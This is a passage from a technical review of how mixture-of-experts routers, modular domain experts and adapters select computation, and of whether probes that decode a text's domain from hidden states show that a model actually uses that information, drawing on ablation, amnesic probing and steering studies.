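Suppose a hidden state is (2, 1) and four experts have the rows (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (1, 1). Their scores are 2, 1, −2 and 3. If k is 2, the layer runs the fourth and first experts, and the usual formula, softmax, converts their scores to weights of 0.73 and 0.27.

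Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model with 30.5 billion parameters, has 128 experts in each of its 48 layers and uses eight per layer for each token. For the ibuprofen question, which has about 14 tokens, it would therefore make more than 5,000 selections, each for one token in one layer rather than for the whole question. To compare texts, researchers count how often the model uses each expert on each text.

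### Similar hidden states, similar experts

Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, start from a simple property of this rule. Because the router is a linear map,

‖P h₁ − P h₂‖ ≤ ‖P‖ · ‖h₁ − h₂‖,

where ‖P‖ is the most that P can stretch a vector. Tokens with similar hidden states therefore get similar scores and mostly the same experts. The team proves a tighter version of this limit and confirms the pattern on five models. If medical and legal texts have different hidden states, a difference in their experts needs no further explanation.

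Very different hidden states can also lead to nearly the same experts, because a router reduces thousands of numbers to perhaps 128 scores and most directions in the hidden state don't affect those scores. The team's plots show this, although they wrote in the abstract that similar hidden states are "both necessary and sufficient" to explain similar expert use. A probe could therefore detect a domain difference that has no effect on routing.

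Training can even make the router less sensitive to such a difference. Many developers add a load-balancing penalty to keep the router from sending most tokens to a few experts. Wang and colleagues write each hidden state as μ + ξ, where μ is the part that all tokens share. If μ raised some experts' scores more than others, tokens would concentrate on those experts. The penalty therefore pushes the router towards letting μ affect all scores equally, which leaves the ranking unchanged. In a batch of mostly medical text, μ would include the features that mark text as medical. This may explain an earlier finding they cite, that models balanced over small batches use the same experts for every topic.

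### Evidence against domain experts

The developers of Mixtral, an open mixture-of-experts model, found in 2024 that its routing followed syntax more closely than topic. *RouterInterp* (2026) repeated their analysis on a newer model using the Pile, a large text collection divided by source. For each expert and source, it divided the source's share of the expert's tokens by the source's share of the corpus. The ratios clustered around 1, whereas if experts specialised by source, most would be near zero and a few would be very high. *RouterInterp* suggests that each expert covers a scattered collection of very small domains. *The Illusion of Specialization* (2026) describes a "standing committee" of experts that a model uses heavily in every domain.

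Wang and colleagues ran written solutions to 30 competition problems through three mixture-of-experts models and compared the experts that handled 80% of each solution's tokens. They measured overlap as the number of experts two solutions shared divided by the number that either used, so two solutions with 16 experts each overlap by 60% if they share 12. Solutions to the same problem by different models overlapped by about 60%, which was no higher than the overlap between one model's solutions to different problems. This shows that the writer's style can matter as much as the particular problem, but it is weak evidence about domains because every text was a mathematics solution.

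Second, they gave the model Ling-mini pairs of related queries, such as requests to explain one concept in plain and in mathematical language. Expert use within each pair was nearly identical during prefill, but during generation it stayed similar for some pairs and diverged for others.

The third observation is that the later layers of gpt-oss-20b used almost exactly the same experts during prefill for a question from Humanity's Last Exam and a passage about the history of Wimbledon. To test how general this was, the team kept only 12 of the 32 experts in the last two layers, chosen based on their use on one handwritten paragraph. The model's prediction error on prompts about four different topics rose by less than 10%. It rose much more when the text included an answer, so the removed experts mattered during generation.

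### Evidence from faster serving

In *ELDR*, Choi, Cho and colleagues (2026) found much more structure while trying to speed up text generation. A server generates answers for many users at once, and at each step it must load the weights of every expert that any of their tokens uses. If the requests on one machine use the same experts, the machine loads fewer weights and produces each token sooner.

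The ELDR system counts how many prefill tokens each expert receives in each layer. It gives less weight to experts that nearly every request uses, groups requests with similar counts, and assigns one group to each machine. The machines all run the same model, so a poor assignment slows processing but doesn't change the answer.

The team tested three models with 26 to 120 billion parameters. Batches from a single field (code, mathematics, medicine or law) used 17–21% fewer distinct experts than mixed batches of the same size, and single-language batches used 3–10% fewer. A request's expert use during prefill predicted its use during generation, with an average correlation of 0.69, compared with 0.18 when the team paired one request's prefill with another's generation. ELDR reduced the median time per token by 8.6–14.5% on the four fields and 5.4–9.8% on the languages, averaged over request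 rates, compared with assigning requests to the machines in turn.

At the median, ELDR was also 1.4–4.6% faster than a system that knew each request's true field, and 2.9–7.9% faster than one that knew its true language. Even when all requests were in English, it was 8.3% faster. Expert use must therefore distinguish requests more finely than these labels do.

But the four fields also come from different benchmarks, and all the legal requests come from one collection. Which experts are used could therefore depend on question format or source as well as subject, and the same is true of a probe's labels. The language result has a similar weakness, since Chinese and Russian use different scripts from English.

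### What accounts for the difference

The two studies asked different questions with different methods:

| | Wang and colleagues | Choi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Main comparison | single texts and pairs of queries | about 1,000 requests per model and workload |
| Layers | each layer separately | the combination that best predicts generation |
| Measure | cosine or share of common experts | correlation, and distinct experts per batch |
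| Output length | up to thousands of tokens | capped at 512 tokens in the serving tests |

The choice of model explains part of the disagreement. Wang and colleagues saw no comparable collapse in ERNIE-4.5-21B, which doesn't write out its reasoning before answering. Removing the chat template from gpt-oss-20b reduced the collapse in that model. They suspect that gpt-oss starts every answer with the same few tokens and that its late hidden states prepare for these tokens whatever the prompt. They haven't tested this, but it fits ELDR's results, in which the link between prefill and generation was weakest for the larger gpt-oss model.

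The choice of layers also matters, since the collapse affects the last few layers, while ELDR uses many. Dropping the least useful layers improved ELDR's predictions only slightly, so the structure it uses must be spread over much of the network.

The measures also differ in what counts as similar. Suppose one text sends 30%, 30%, 20% and 20% of its tokens to four experts, and another sends 30%, 20%, 30% and 20%. The cosine between these lists is 0.96, close to the maximum of 1, but their correlation is zero. Wang and colleagues used cosines for the query pairs, which probably shared much of their wording. This can't explain the Wimbledon case, where removing experts confirmed the result.

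The studies largely agree on broad categories. Wang and colleagues compared 100 ordinary web texts with 100 mathematical ones. They found that texts from different collections had less similar hidden states than texts from the same collection, and that less similar texts tended to use less similar experts. Their argument against specialisation is strongest for single problems and particular layers. ELDR's thousands of requests are stronger evidence than three pairs of queries on how well prefill predicts generation, though a correlation of 0.69 leaves about half the variance unexplained.

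Counting which experts a text uses can also miss specialisation. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) separately measures which tokens the router sends to an expert and which words the expert's output makes more likely. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) examines individual neurons inside experts and finds that their order of importance changes with the domain, so two domains can be routed to the same expert and still use different parts of it.

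### Routing without a router

If hidden states largely determine the choice of experts, the router's own weights may hardly matter. *Self-Routing* (Mohamud, Wagner and Ravanelli, 2026) removes them. Its layers use the numbers at a few fixed positions in the hidden state, such as the last eight of 768, directly as the scores of eight experts.

They trained versions of GPT-2 with about 520 million parameters and tested them on HellaSwag, in which a model picks the most plausible continuation of a text:

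| Routing | HellaSwag accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| No experts | 33.3 |
| New random scores each time | 32.8 |
| Learned router | 38.5 |
| Fixed random router | 38.9 |
| Self-Routing | 39.0 |

The choice of experts has to depend on the token, since random scores made the experts useless. As long as the choice depended on the token, it didn't matter whether the router was learned, random or missing. In three repeated runs, Self-Routing and the learned router differed by no more than the margin of error. The largest model in the study had 2 billion parameters, so the result may not hold for current large models.

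Mohamud and colleagues trained each model with the rule in place, so training had to put useful routing scores in the last eight numbers of the hidden states, which wouldn't necessarily contain them otherwise. As evidence that it did, they show that hidden states sent to different experts form clearer groups in these routing positions than in other positions. This is close to circular, because the largest number in the routing positions determines the expert.

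The experts appeared to specialise in kinds of token, such as punctuation, numbers and word fragments, rather than subjects. However, the analysis looked at the 20 tokens each expert received most often. *The Expert Strikes Back* warns that common function words dominate any such count, so the top 20 might not show that an expert handled most medical terms.

### Whether the router picks good experts

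A router can select experts consistently and still select poor ones. Yoon, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Experts Misrouted?*, tested for this in four open models with 7 to 30 billion parameters. They took correct solutions to mathematics problems and, at one token and one layer at a time, replaced the selected experts with each of 32 alternative sets of the same size. For each set, they ran the rest of the model and recorded the probability of the actual next token.

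In the last layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B, the choice of experts made almost no difference for 79% of tokens, because nearly every set predicted the next token with high confidence. The router did poorly on the 7% of tokens that the team calls "fragile", where the alternatives gave the correct token an average probability of at most 50%. For these tokens, the router's choice gave the correct token an average probability of 40%, compared with 61% for the best set. The router chose the best of the 33 sets for only 0.8% of fragile tokens, compared with 3% expected by chance.

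These figures make the router look worse than it is. The team identified the best set by looking at the correct next token, which a router can't do. The router's choice was also among the ten best for 37% of fragile tokens, slightly more often than chance, so it seems to be about average. This would be expected if the alternatives, which the team drew using the router's own scores, include both better and worse sets.

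Training gives the router little signal for improving its choices on hard tokens, because the prediction error depends only on the experts that ran and doesn't show whether another set would have done better. Yoon and colleagues retrained only the last layer's router on comparisons between sets of experts, changing less than 0.001% of the parameters. Two models then became slightly more likely to solve competition problems within a given number of attempts, so the router could learn at least some of the better choices. These results don't measure domain, but they mean that even perfectly separated medical and legal experts wouldn't guarantee good routing on hard tokens.

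### Modules trained on separate domains

Developers can train each expert on a chosen domain instead of waiting for experts to specialise. *DEMix Layers* (2021) does this with source labels. Every layer has one expert for each domain, and during training a text passes only through the expert for its source. Developers can later add an expert for a new domain or remove an existing one.

A new text has no label, so DEMix runs the experts and weights their predictions by the probability of each domain given the words so far. This is the sum used earlier to explain why a model might track domains, but with an actual expert behind each term. The weights come from Bayes' rule,

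p(domain | text) ∝ p(domain) · p(text | domain),

where the last factor is the probability that the domain's expert assigned to the text so far. Suppose the medical and legal experts start with equal weights, and the medical expert gives each of the 14 tokens in the ibuprofen question a probability 1.2 times as high. The odds are then 1.2¹⁴, or about 13 to 1, and the medical expert gets 93% of the weight. No task prompt or probe is involved. The system identifies the domain from the experts' predictions and not from their hidden states, at the cost of running several experts.

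In *Branch-Train-Merge*, Li, Gururangan and colleagues (2022) made each expert a complete language model. They copied an existing model, trained each copy separately on a domain such as scientific or legal text, and then combined the copies. The combined model predicted text better than a standard model trained with the same compute, on both the training domains and others. The combined model did not perform well when they divided the training data at random, which shows that the gain depends on specialisation, not just on having several models. A 2023 version finds the domains by clustering the training texts automatically, so it doesn't need source labels.

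Later methods merge the separate models into one. *Branch-Train-MiX* (2024) uses their feed-forward blocks as the experts of a single model, averages the remaining weights, and trains the merged model again with a learned router. *MixtureKit* (2025) criticizes this approach because the original models no longer exist as separate parts, and describes a 2025 alternative, Branch-Train-Stitch, which leaves them intact and adds connections that pass hidden states between them and a central model. *FlexOlmo* (2025) freezes the shared layers and trains only the experts' feed-forward weights. *Train Separately, Merge Together* (2026) also combines independently trained domain experts and uses a small router to coordinate them.

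### Choosing an adapter

An adapter is a small set of extra weights that specialises a frozen model, so one model can serve many domains by switching adapters. In *What the Router Sees Matters*, Pichlmeier, Müller and colleagues (2026) studied how the choice of adapter depends on the way hidden states are pooled. They took 70,000 texts from seven datasets, including medical exams in English and Chinese, car manuals, and requests to software functions in 42 languages. They pooled the hidden states of Llama 3.1 8B in several ways, divided the texts into eight clusters with k-means, and trained one adapter per cluster.

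Average pooling largely grouped the texts by language and format, and split the function requests into English and non-English. The team's alternative, Funnel pooling, is a small trained network that reduces the hidden states of all tokens to 64 vectors, then 16, then one. Training moves each question's vector close to that of its correct answer. Two weather forecast requests in different languages lead to the same function call, so their vectors should end up close together. With Funnel pooling, the function requests formed clusters for travel, entertainment and communication, each containing at least ten languages.

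The improvement in topic purity is smaller than this example suggests. The average purity of the eight clusters, not weighted by size, rose from 0.59 with average pooling to 0.66 with Funnel pooling, using topics that another language model had assigned. Purity fell for medicine. Average pooling put the medical questions mainly into two clusters, each in a single language, with purities of 0.97 and 0.99. The two medical clusters from Funnel pooling each mixed three languages and had purities of only 0.54 and 0.67. A router that only has to recognise medical questions would do better with average pooling here.

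The pooling method made almost no difference to answer accuracy. Adapters averaged 65–66% with every method at layers 15 and 23, and 66% when the team trained one per dataset. A single adapter trained on all the data scored 63%. This gap may not be due to routing, because the single adapter received as many training steps as each of the eight adapters, or an eighth of their total. At least half of the gap comes from the car manuals, where extra training on specific facts would help most.

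To choose an adapter from hidden states and continue in the same pass, the system must leave the layers up to the reading point unadapted. Reading at a later layer might reveal more about the query, but it leaves fewer layers for the adapter to change. Accuracy held up when the team read the hidden states at layer 7 of 32, but fell to about 62% at layer 15 and 59% at layer 27.

### Requirements for modular use

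A modular system must be able to separate its inputs by whatever distinguishes its modules. Clusters that follow language help if one adapter is for Chinese and another for English, but not if both languages need the same medical adapter. Purity measures only how well a cluster matches one chosen label, so the developer has to decide which label matters before judging the clusters.

As with whole models, the modules must differ in skill for routing to help. Running every module on every group of inputs would test this directly. Pichlmeier and colleagues' nearly constant accuracy suggests that many of their adapters were interchangeable, but they would have had to send queries to the wrong adapters to confirm it.

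The system also needs a rule for inputs that fit no module. Nearest-cluster selection and probes with fixed labels always return an answer, even for the question about bicycle repair. When several machines have nearly equal similarity, ELDR picks the least busy one. This is safe only because its machines all run the same model. With adapters, a wrong choice can make the answer worse, so the unmodified base model is a more sensible fallback.

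Detecting such inputs is harder. Wang and colleagues found that routers inside mixtures of experts assign less confident scores to texts with shuffled or reversed words, but a normal sentence on an unfamiliar subject is a much subtler case. DEMix's weights don't solve the problem either, because they only compare the experts with one another. If the medical and legal experts both predict the bicycle question badly, but the medical expert gives each of its 14 tokens 1.2 times the probability that the legal one does, the medical expert still gets 93% of the weight. Comparing its predictions with those of a general model would show that neither expert fits.

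## Whether the model uses the domain information a probe finds

Modular systems such as DEMix are designed to use domain information, which determines the weights of their experts and so affects the answer. An ordinary language model has no component designed to use it. A probe may recover "medical" from the model's hidden states even if the later layers don't use that information to produce the answer.

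Suppose a hidden state has only two numbers, h₁ and h₂, and the rest of the model computes its output as 3h₁. If h₂ is 1 for medical texts and −1 for legal ones, a probe can read the domain perfectly, but changing h₂ never changes the output. The domain is *decodable* from this hidden state even though the model doesn't *use* it, so only a causal test can show that a model uses the domain information a probe finds.

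### A model that only copies

A model could copy every input token into its hidden states unchanged and always output the same word. Its hidden states would contain the whole text, so a strong enough probe could identify the domain as well as any text classifier. The probe could also identify the language, the genre or whether the text mentions a particular word. The probe would do all the classifying, and the model's output would not depend on any of these properties.

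*Pareto Probing* (2020) describes the usual remedy of keeping probes simple so that they can't learn the task by themselves. But even a linear probe can succeed on the copying model. Suppose each hidden state has one number per word in the vocabulary, with a 1 for the current word and 0 everywhere else. The average over a text is then a list of word frequencies, and a linear probe on that list is a bag-of-words classifier. It could recognise many medical texts from words like "ibuprofen" alone.

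Real transformers do much more than copy their input, but information about the original tokens stays in the residual stream unless a later layer cancels it. If a probe clearly beats both text baselines and an untrained network, the trained model has probably computed something useful about the domain, but it may not use the result.

An external router can still benefit from such information, because it reads the hidden states itself.

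### Properties the task does not need

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested whether networks encode properties that cannot help with their task. The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. They selected about 70,000 training pairs from a large dataset for this task, choosing pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense. Since the tense never varied, it couldn't help a network choose the right answer.

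They trained several older kinds of network, not transformers, on these pairs. They then trained probes on other sentences to tell past from present tense, a task where guessing would score 50%. For one network, the probe scored 82.8%, compared with 82.9% when the training pairs had mixed tenses. Results were similar for whether the subject or object was singular or plural.

Much of the information about tense came from the networks' initial word vectors, which had been pretrained on a different task. In a separate comparison, starting from random word vectors lowered the tense probe's accuracy from 82.5% to 61.4%. This is close to the copying model, since the information was largely in the input vectors and remained in the network's output. But Ravichander and colleagues also found that networks encoded artificial properties well above chance when these were random noise with respect to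 the task.

Unlike the models in the experiment, language models benefit from knowing the tense or the domain, because it helps them predict the next word. The experiment therefore doesn't suggest that they ignore domains, only that a probe can be accurate whether or not a model uses the information the probe finds.

*Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) gives a more recent example, using transformers trained on bracket sequences, a task whose correct solution is known. Probes could read three properties from the hidden states: how deeply the brackets were nested, how far apart they were in the nested structure, and which open bracket had to close next. Removing the directions for depth and distance had almost no effect on performance, while blocking the attention link to the bracket that had to close next made performance collapse. The two interventions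 differ in kind, so the contrast may partly reflect how thoroughly each removed its target.

### Removing a property

To find out which properties a model uses, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, removed them from hidden states and measured the loss. They trained a linear classifier to predict the property and deleted the directions that it relied on. For a direction w of length 1, deletion means

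h′ = h − (w · h) w.

For example, if h = (3, 4) and w = (0, 1), then h′ = (3, 0). They then trained a new classifier on the changed states, deleted its directions too, and repeated this until no linear classifier did better than always choosing the most common label.

They applied this to the last layer of BERT and passed the changed states to the part of the model that predicts words. For comparison, they deleted the same number of random directions. The table covers six grammatical and semantic properties. Its values are percentages, except in the first column of figures. Before any deletion, BERT predicted about 94% of the words correctly.

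| Property | Directions deleted | Most common label | Probe accuracy | Word accuracy after deletion | After random deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 738 | 11.4 | 76.0 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, fine | 585 | 13.2 | 89.5 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, coarse | 264 | 31.8 | 92.3 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named entity | 133 | 86.1 | 93.5 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 59.3 | 85.1 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
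| End of a phrase | 22 | 58.5 | 83.1 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Probes identified where phrases start and end much better than chance, but deleting this information did not reduce BERT's accuracy. Deleting the coarse part of speech reduced it by 32 percentage points, compared with 4.5 for deleting random directions. Across the six properties, probe accuracy was almost uncorrelated with how much deleting the property reduced BERT's accuracy, although six properties are too few to estimate a correlation well.

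The large loss for grammatical relations is weaker evidence that BERT uses them than its size suggests. BERT's hidden states have 768 dimensions, so deleting 738 directions leaves little information of any kind, and deleting random directions was nearly as harmful. When Elazar and colleagues gave the true labels back to the model and retrained the word-prediction part, accuracy recovered to 93% for fine-grained part of speech but only to 74% for grammatical relations, so the deletion for grammatical relations had also removed other information.

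BERT could see the words it had to predict in this experiment, but in a second one they were hidden, as in its training. Deleting information about where phrases start and end then lowered accuracy by 0.8 and 1.5 points respectively, compared with 0.3 and 0.4 for deleting random directions. A model can therefore use a property in one setting and not in another. The experiments also tested only the last layer, and Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries in earlier layers.

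### Neurons for French, Go and patents

These experiments studied grammatical properties. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) came closer to domains by looking for neurons that identify a text's language or source. A neuron here is one of the numbers inside a feed-forward step. They used *sparse probes*, which are linear classifiers restricted to a few neurons, on seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

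A single neuron was often enough to identify a text's domain. One neuron responds to French, another to Go code, and a third to documents from the US patent office. Many programming languages have the keyword "return", but the Go neuron is active on it only in Go code. Knowing the language would help the model predict what follows, which may be what such neurons are for.

The neurons' categories don't exactly match human ones. The French neuron also responds to French names in other languages, and many code neurons are inactive in comments, which are ordinary prose within a program file. The patent neuron responds to a source of text, which combines a subject with a distinctive style.

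To test whether the models use these neurons, Gurnee and colleagues fixed one neuron at zero for every token and measured the prediction error. The error rose clearly in the matching context and hardly at all elsewhere. Zeroing one neuron raised the error on French texts by 8% on average in the model with 70 million parameters, but by only 0.2% in the model with 6.9 billion.

The larger model may still use the fact that a text is French at least as much as the smaller one does. It has about 524,000 neurons, compared with 12,000 in the smaller one, and several of them may carry the same information. A sparse probe can miss these duplicates because adding them wouldn't improve its predictions.

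Later studies used *sparse autoencoders*, networks that rewrite a hidden state as a combination of a few directions, called features, from a long list. *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) removed the two features most specific to each language, which raised the prediction error much more in that language than in others. In Gemma 2 2B, removing several French features together hurt the model's predictions of French text more than removing them separately would suggest, as expected if the features can partly replace each other.

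*LangFIR* (2026) obtained similar results with Llama 3.1 8B, except for English, where removing the features had almost no effect in most layers. A model trained largely on English probably does use the fact that a text is English, but *LangFIR* suggests that this information may be spread over many features, of which the method removes only two.

### Neurons that a domain's tasks need

Larger models also have neurons that matter mainly for one kind of task. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) covers 46 tasks in six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. Its four domains are language, formal reasoning (including arithmetic and code), reasoning about the physical world and reasoning about other people. These are kinds of task more than subjects of texts.

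For each task, they wrote pairs of inputs that differ slightly but have different answers, such as "86 + 15" and "86 + 16". They estimated the importance of each neuron as

(a′ − a) · g,

where a and a′ are its values on the two inputs, and g is how strongly a small change in the neuron would affect the model's preference between the two answers. Then they took the 0.1% most important neurons for one task, replaced their values with those from the alternative input, and tested the model on other tasks. The table shows the average loss of accuracy in percentage points:

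| Neurons from | Other tasks in the same domain | Tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 | under 0.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 |

Over all pairs of tasks, the loss was 25.9 points within a domain and 2.5 across domains. This is strong causal evidence that the models rely on different neurons for different kinds of task. Shared vocabulary probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because GPT-2, which cannot solve the reasoning tasks, separated language from the other domains but not the three kinds of reasoning from one another.

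However, the method is unlikely to find neurons that signal the domain itself. A neuron that signals arithmetic would have nearly the same value on "86 + 15" and "86 + 16", so a′ − a would be close to zero and the neuron would get a low score. The method finds neurons that carry what differs between the inputs, such as the numbers or the result. Han and colleagues report similar losses when they set the neurons to zero or to their average value, but they used the same score to choose the neurons.

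Two other studies use categories closer to a router's. *Neuron Level Analysis of Large Language Model in Legal Domain Reasoning* (2026) suppressed the neurons with the most influence on legal tasks in seven open models. Accuracy collapsed, but not when the same number of random neurons were suppressed. Some of the influential neurons mattered for all seven tasks tested, legal or not. When these were left out, suppressing the rest harmed only the task used to identify them. The three legal benchmarks shared relatively many influential neurons, perhaps because they need the same legal knowledge.

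*Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* removed the neurons it had ranked highest for code from six models. The models' accuracy on two programming benchmarks fell to at most 0.4%, whereas removing the same number of low-ranked neurons lowered accuracy by less than five points. The top-ranked neurons are therefore necessary for code, but they may not be specific to it, because some also ranked highly for other domains.

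These experiments show that models need certain neurons to solve legal problems or write programs. A model could have such neurons without representing the label "legal". Damaging neurons that hold legal knowledge would lower accuracy even if every signal about the domain remained intact.

### Readable early, effective late

Wei, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameters to Answers*, changed individual directions in hidden states instead of switching off neurons. They studied how a model retrieves a fact from its weights and how it selects between facts already in its hidden states. They call both functions "routing", but neither involves choosing a model or an expert. Their questions were about countries, not domains, so the paper is relevant here mainly for its method.

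For retrieval, they asked Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct which continent a country is in. They took the difference between the last token's hidden states for, say, Kenya and China, and subtracted the parts associated with the continents and with selection. What remained was a direction r that indicates which country the question is about. They then tested this direction on other wordings of the questions, using two interventions,

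h′ = h − αr  and  h′ = h − 2αr,

where α is the position of the hidden state along r, measured from the midpoint between the two questions. The first deletes the difference along r, and the second reverses it, so that a Kenya question has the China value in that direction.

The direction identified the right country on every test question at all 36 layers, but deleting or reversing it measurably affected the answers only at layers 28 to 36. If the team had relied on the direction's accuracy alone, they would have concluded that the model depends on this information from the first layer.

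Deleting the direction at layer 32 reduced the model's preference for the correct continent more than random changes of the same length did, but the model still preferred the correct continent on all 96 questions. Reversing the direction made it prefer the other country's continent on 15 questions. Replacing the whole hidden state with that of the other question did so on all 96, so the direction carried only part of the relevant information.

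To study selection, Wei and colleagues gave the model two facts, such as "Kenya has marker dax" and "China has marker fep", and asked for the first or second marker. They used this task to find a direction for choosing between available answers. On questions about continents, deleting that direction had a consistent effect only in Qwen, and only when the answer had to be an adjective such as "African". Llama and Gemma models with 3 and 4 billion parameters showed no stable effect with any answer format.

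A stricter experiment gave the base version of Qwen2.5-3B questions that named two countries and asked for the capital of one. The team changed the selection signal at layer 26, then checked whether they could obtain either capital from the same modified state. They succeeded on 60% to 77% of the questions, depending on the layer and test set, so both capitals were available and the signal helped select one. None of the three instruction-tuned models passed the earlier stages of this test.

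The team tested the effects of the retrieval and selection directions by intervention, but relied on observation alone to find that the request is readable at every layer. They also wanted to show that the model needs the retrieval direction to form the fact in later layers, but the effect of deleting the direction was too uncertain (its 95% interval included zero). Reversing the direction had a clear effect, so one can use it to steer the formation of the fact, but the model may not depend on it in normal use.

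The measured effect also depends on how the researchers compute a direction. When they used a single request direction for all pairs of countries, its influence declined in later layers, but separate directions for each pair still had an effect there. Similarly, a negative result for one "domain direction" would not rule out that the model uses the domain in some other form.

### Domain tags in front of the prompt

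Another way to intervene is to tell the model the domain and see what changes. In *Route-Induced Density and Stability (RIDE)*, Zhang, Li and Li (2026) did this with about 600 queries from three domains: mathematics, following format instructions, and common sense. They compared no prefix with four kinds of short prefix: a correct tag such as "RouteTag=math", an incorrect tag, a placebo tag of meaningless characters, and an instruction such as "You are a Math Expert". They used frozen copies of Qwen3-8B, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Mistral 7B Instruct.

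They wanted to test the idea that a clear domain signal makes the model's computation sparser and its answers more stable. They measured sparsity as

S = (√d − ‖h‖₁ / ‖h‖) / (√d − 1),

where d is the number of coordinates and ‖h‖₁ is the sum of their absolute values. S is 1 if only one coordinate differs from zero, as in (2, 0, 0, 0), and 0 if all have the same size, as in (1, 1, 1, 1).

Correct tags made the hidden states slightly less sparse, the opposite of what the idea predicts. S fell by 0.005 to 0.016 in the early and middle layers. Zhang and colleagues write that the placebo's effect was close to zero, so the tag's meaning seems to matter, not just its presence. But they don't give the placebo figures or any results for incorrect tags, which could have shown whether a model follows the tag or the text when the two conflict.

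The tags also changed the share of last-layer attention that went to domain words such as "equation". The share fell by 4 to 6 percentage points in Llama and Qwen, and rose by about 1.5 points in Mistral. Zhang and colleagues suggest that Llama and Qwen rely on the tag instead of the keywords. However, any added tokens take some of the attention, so the share could fall for that reason alone. The changes were measured against no prefix, but a comparison with the placebo would have shown whether added tokens alone explain the fall.

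Because only the prefix changed, that change caused the effects on sparsity and attention, but the experiment didn't alter the hidden states directly. The evidence for the supposed link between sparsity and stable answers is correlational. With expert instructions, the correlation between the change in sparsity and the change in the model's uncertainty was 0.31 in Qwen, 0.19 in Mistral and 0.14 in Llama. Even in Qwen, the change in sparsity accounts for only about a tenth of the variance in the change in uncertainty.

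The experiment shows that models react to a domain label when given one, but it doesn't show that they infer the domain from unlabelled text and then use it.

### How removal can mislead

Deleting a direction from the hidden states may remove more than the intended property. If most of the medical questions in a dataset are free-form and most of the legal ones are multiple choice, the direction that separates them also encodes the answer format. Deleting it may stop the model from answering multiple-choice questions with a letter, which would lower its accuracy even if it never used the information about subject.

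Removing random directions is a useful but weak control. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) removed small sets of language-related directions from the hidden states of several models while they processed mathematics problems. With three of the models, this made an existing language probe fail on most texts, while removing random directions had no effect on the probe. But removing the main PCA directions, which don't depend on language labels, also substantially reduced the probe's accuracy. Removing any prominent direction can be disruptive, so the control should include directions as prominent as the one being tested.

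*Beyond Accuracy* also shows that information can survive an attempt to remove it, since a new probe trained afterward could still identify the language. The old probe had failed only because the directions it used were missing. Elazar and colleagues reduce this problem by deleting directions repeatedly, but their method removes only what linear classifiers can find, and it may have to delete hundreds of directions to do so.

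Tests can also miss that a model uses information when the model holds more than one copy of it. Suppose two neurons both signal "medical" and the next layer responds if at least one of them is active. Switching off either neuron alone changes nothing, so tests on single neurons would suggest that the model doesn't use the signal. *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) found a case like this for a small grammatical distinction, between function words and content words. Switching off single units for it had a negligible effect on the model's predictions, but removing the whole direction from the layer's output did 148 times as much damage as removing a random direction.

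Domain information is particularly likely to be stored in several places, because many words in a text point to the same domain. If a researcher deletes it from the last token's hidden state, attention in the next layer can retrieve it from the hidden states of earlier words such as "dose" or "ibuprofen". Deleting it at one position and one layer may therefore have no effect, even if the model uses it. Deleting it at every position and layer avoids this problem but is more likely to damage other information.

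Swapping values is often more informative than deleting them. "They discussed the discharge of the" might continue with "patient" in a medical text and "debt" in a legal one. A researcher could find a domain direction using other texts, move the hidden states along it from the medical side to the legal side at every position, and measure whether "debt" becomes more likely and "patient" less likely. Equally large changes along other prominent directions should have less effect, and the language and answer format should stay the same. This would test the domain signal more directly than the studies of legal and programming neurons, which do not test it directly.

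### What each kind of evidence permits

The table is for cases where the researcher has defined the domain labels in advance. The last row is needed because it is easy to read too much into a failed intervention.

| Evidence | What one may conclude | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Separation: hidden states from different domains form groups or lie on different sides of a boundary | The hidden states of these texts differ in a way that matches the labels | Whether the difference is due to subject, format or source, and whether it extends to new texts |
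| Probe accuracy on new texts from the same sources | A classifier can predict the labels of such texts from their hidden states | Whether the probe detects the domain or something that accompanies it |
| Controlled probe accuracy: new sources, balanced formats, text baselines and an untrained model | The trained model's hidden states contain domain information that the controls cannot explain | Whether this information affects any output |
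| Causal effect: a selective change to the domain information alters the output more than suitable controls do | The later computation responds to this information in the setting tested | Whether the model normally needs it, and whether it matters at other layers, on other tasks or in other models |
| No causal effect | The output did not depend measurably on the part that was changed | Whether the model uses copies elsewhere or represents the domain in another form |
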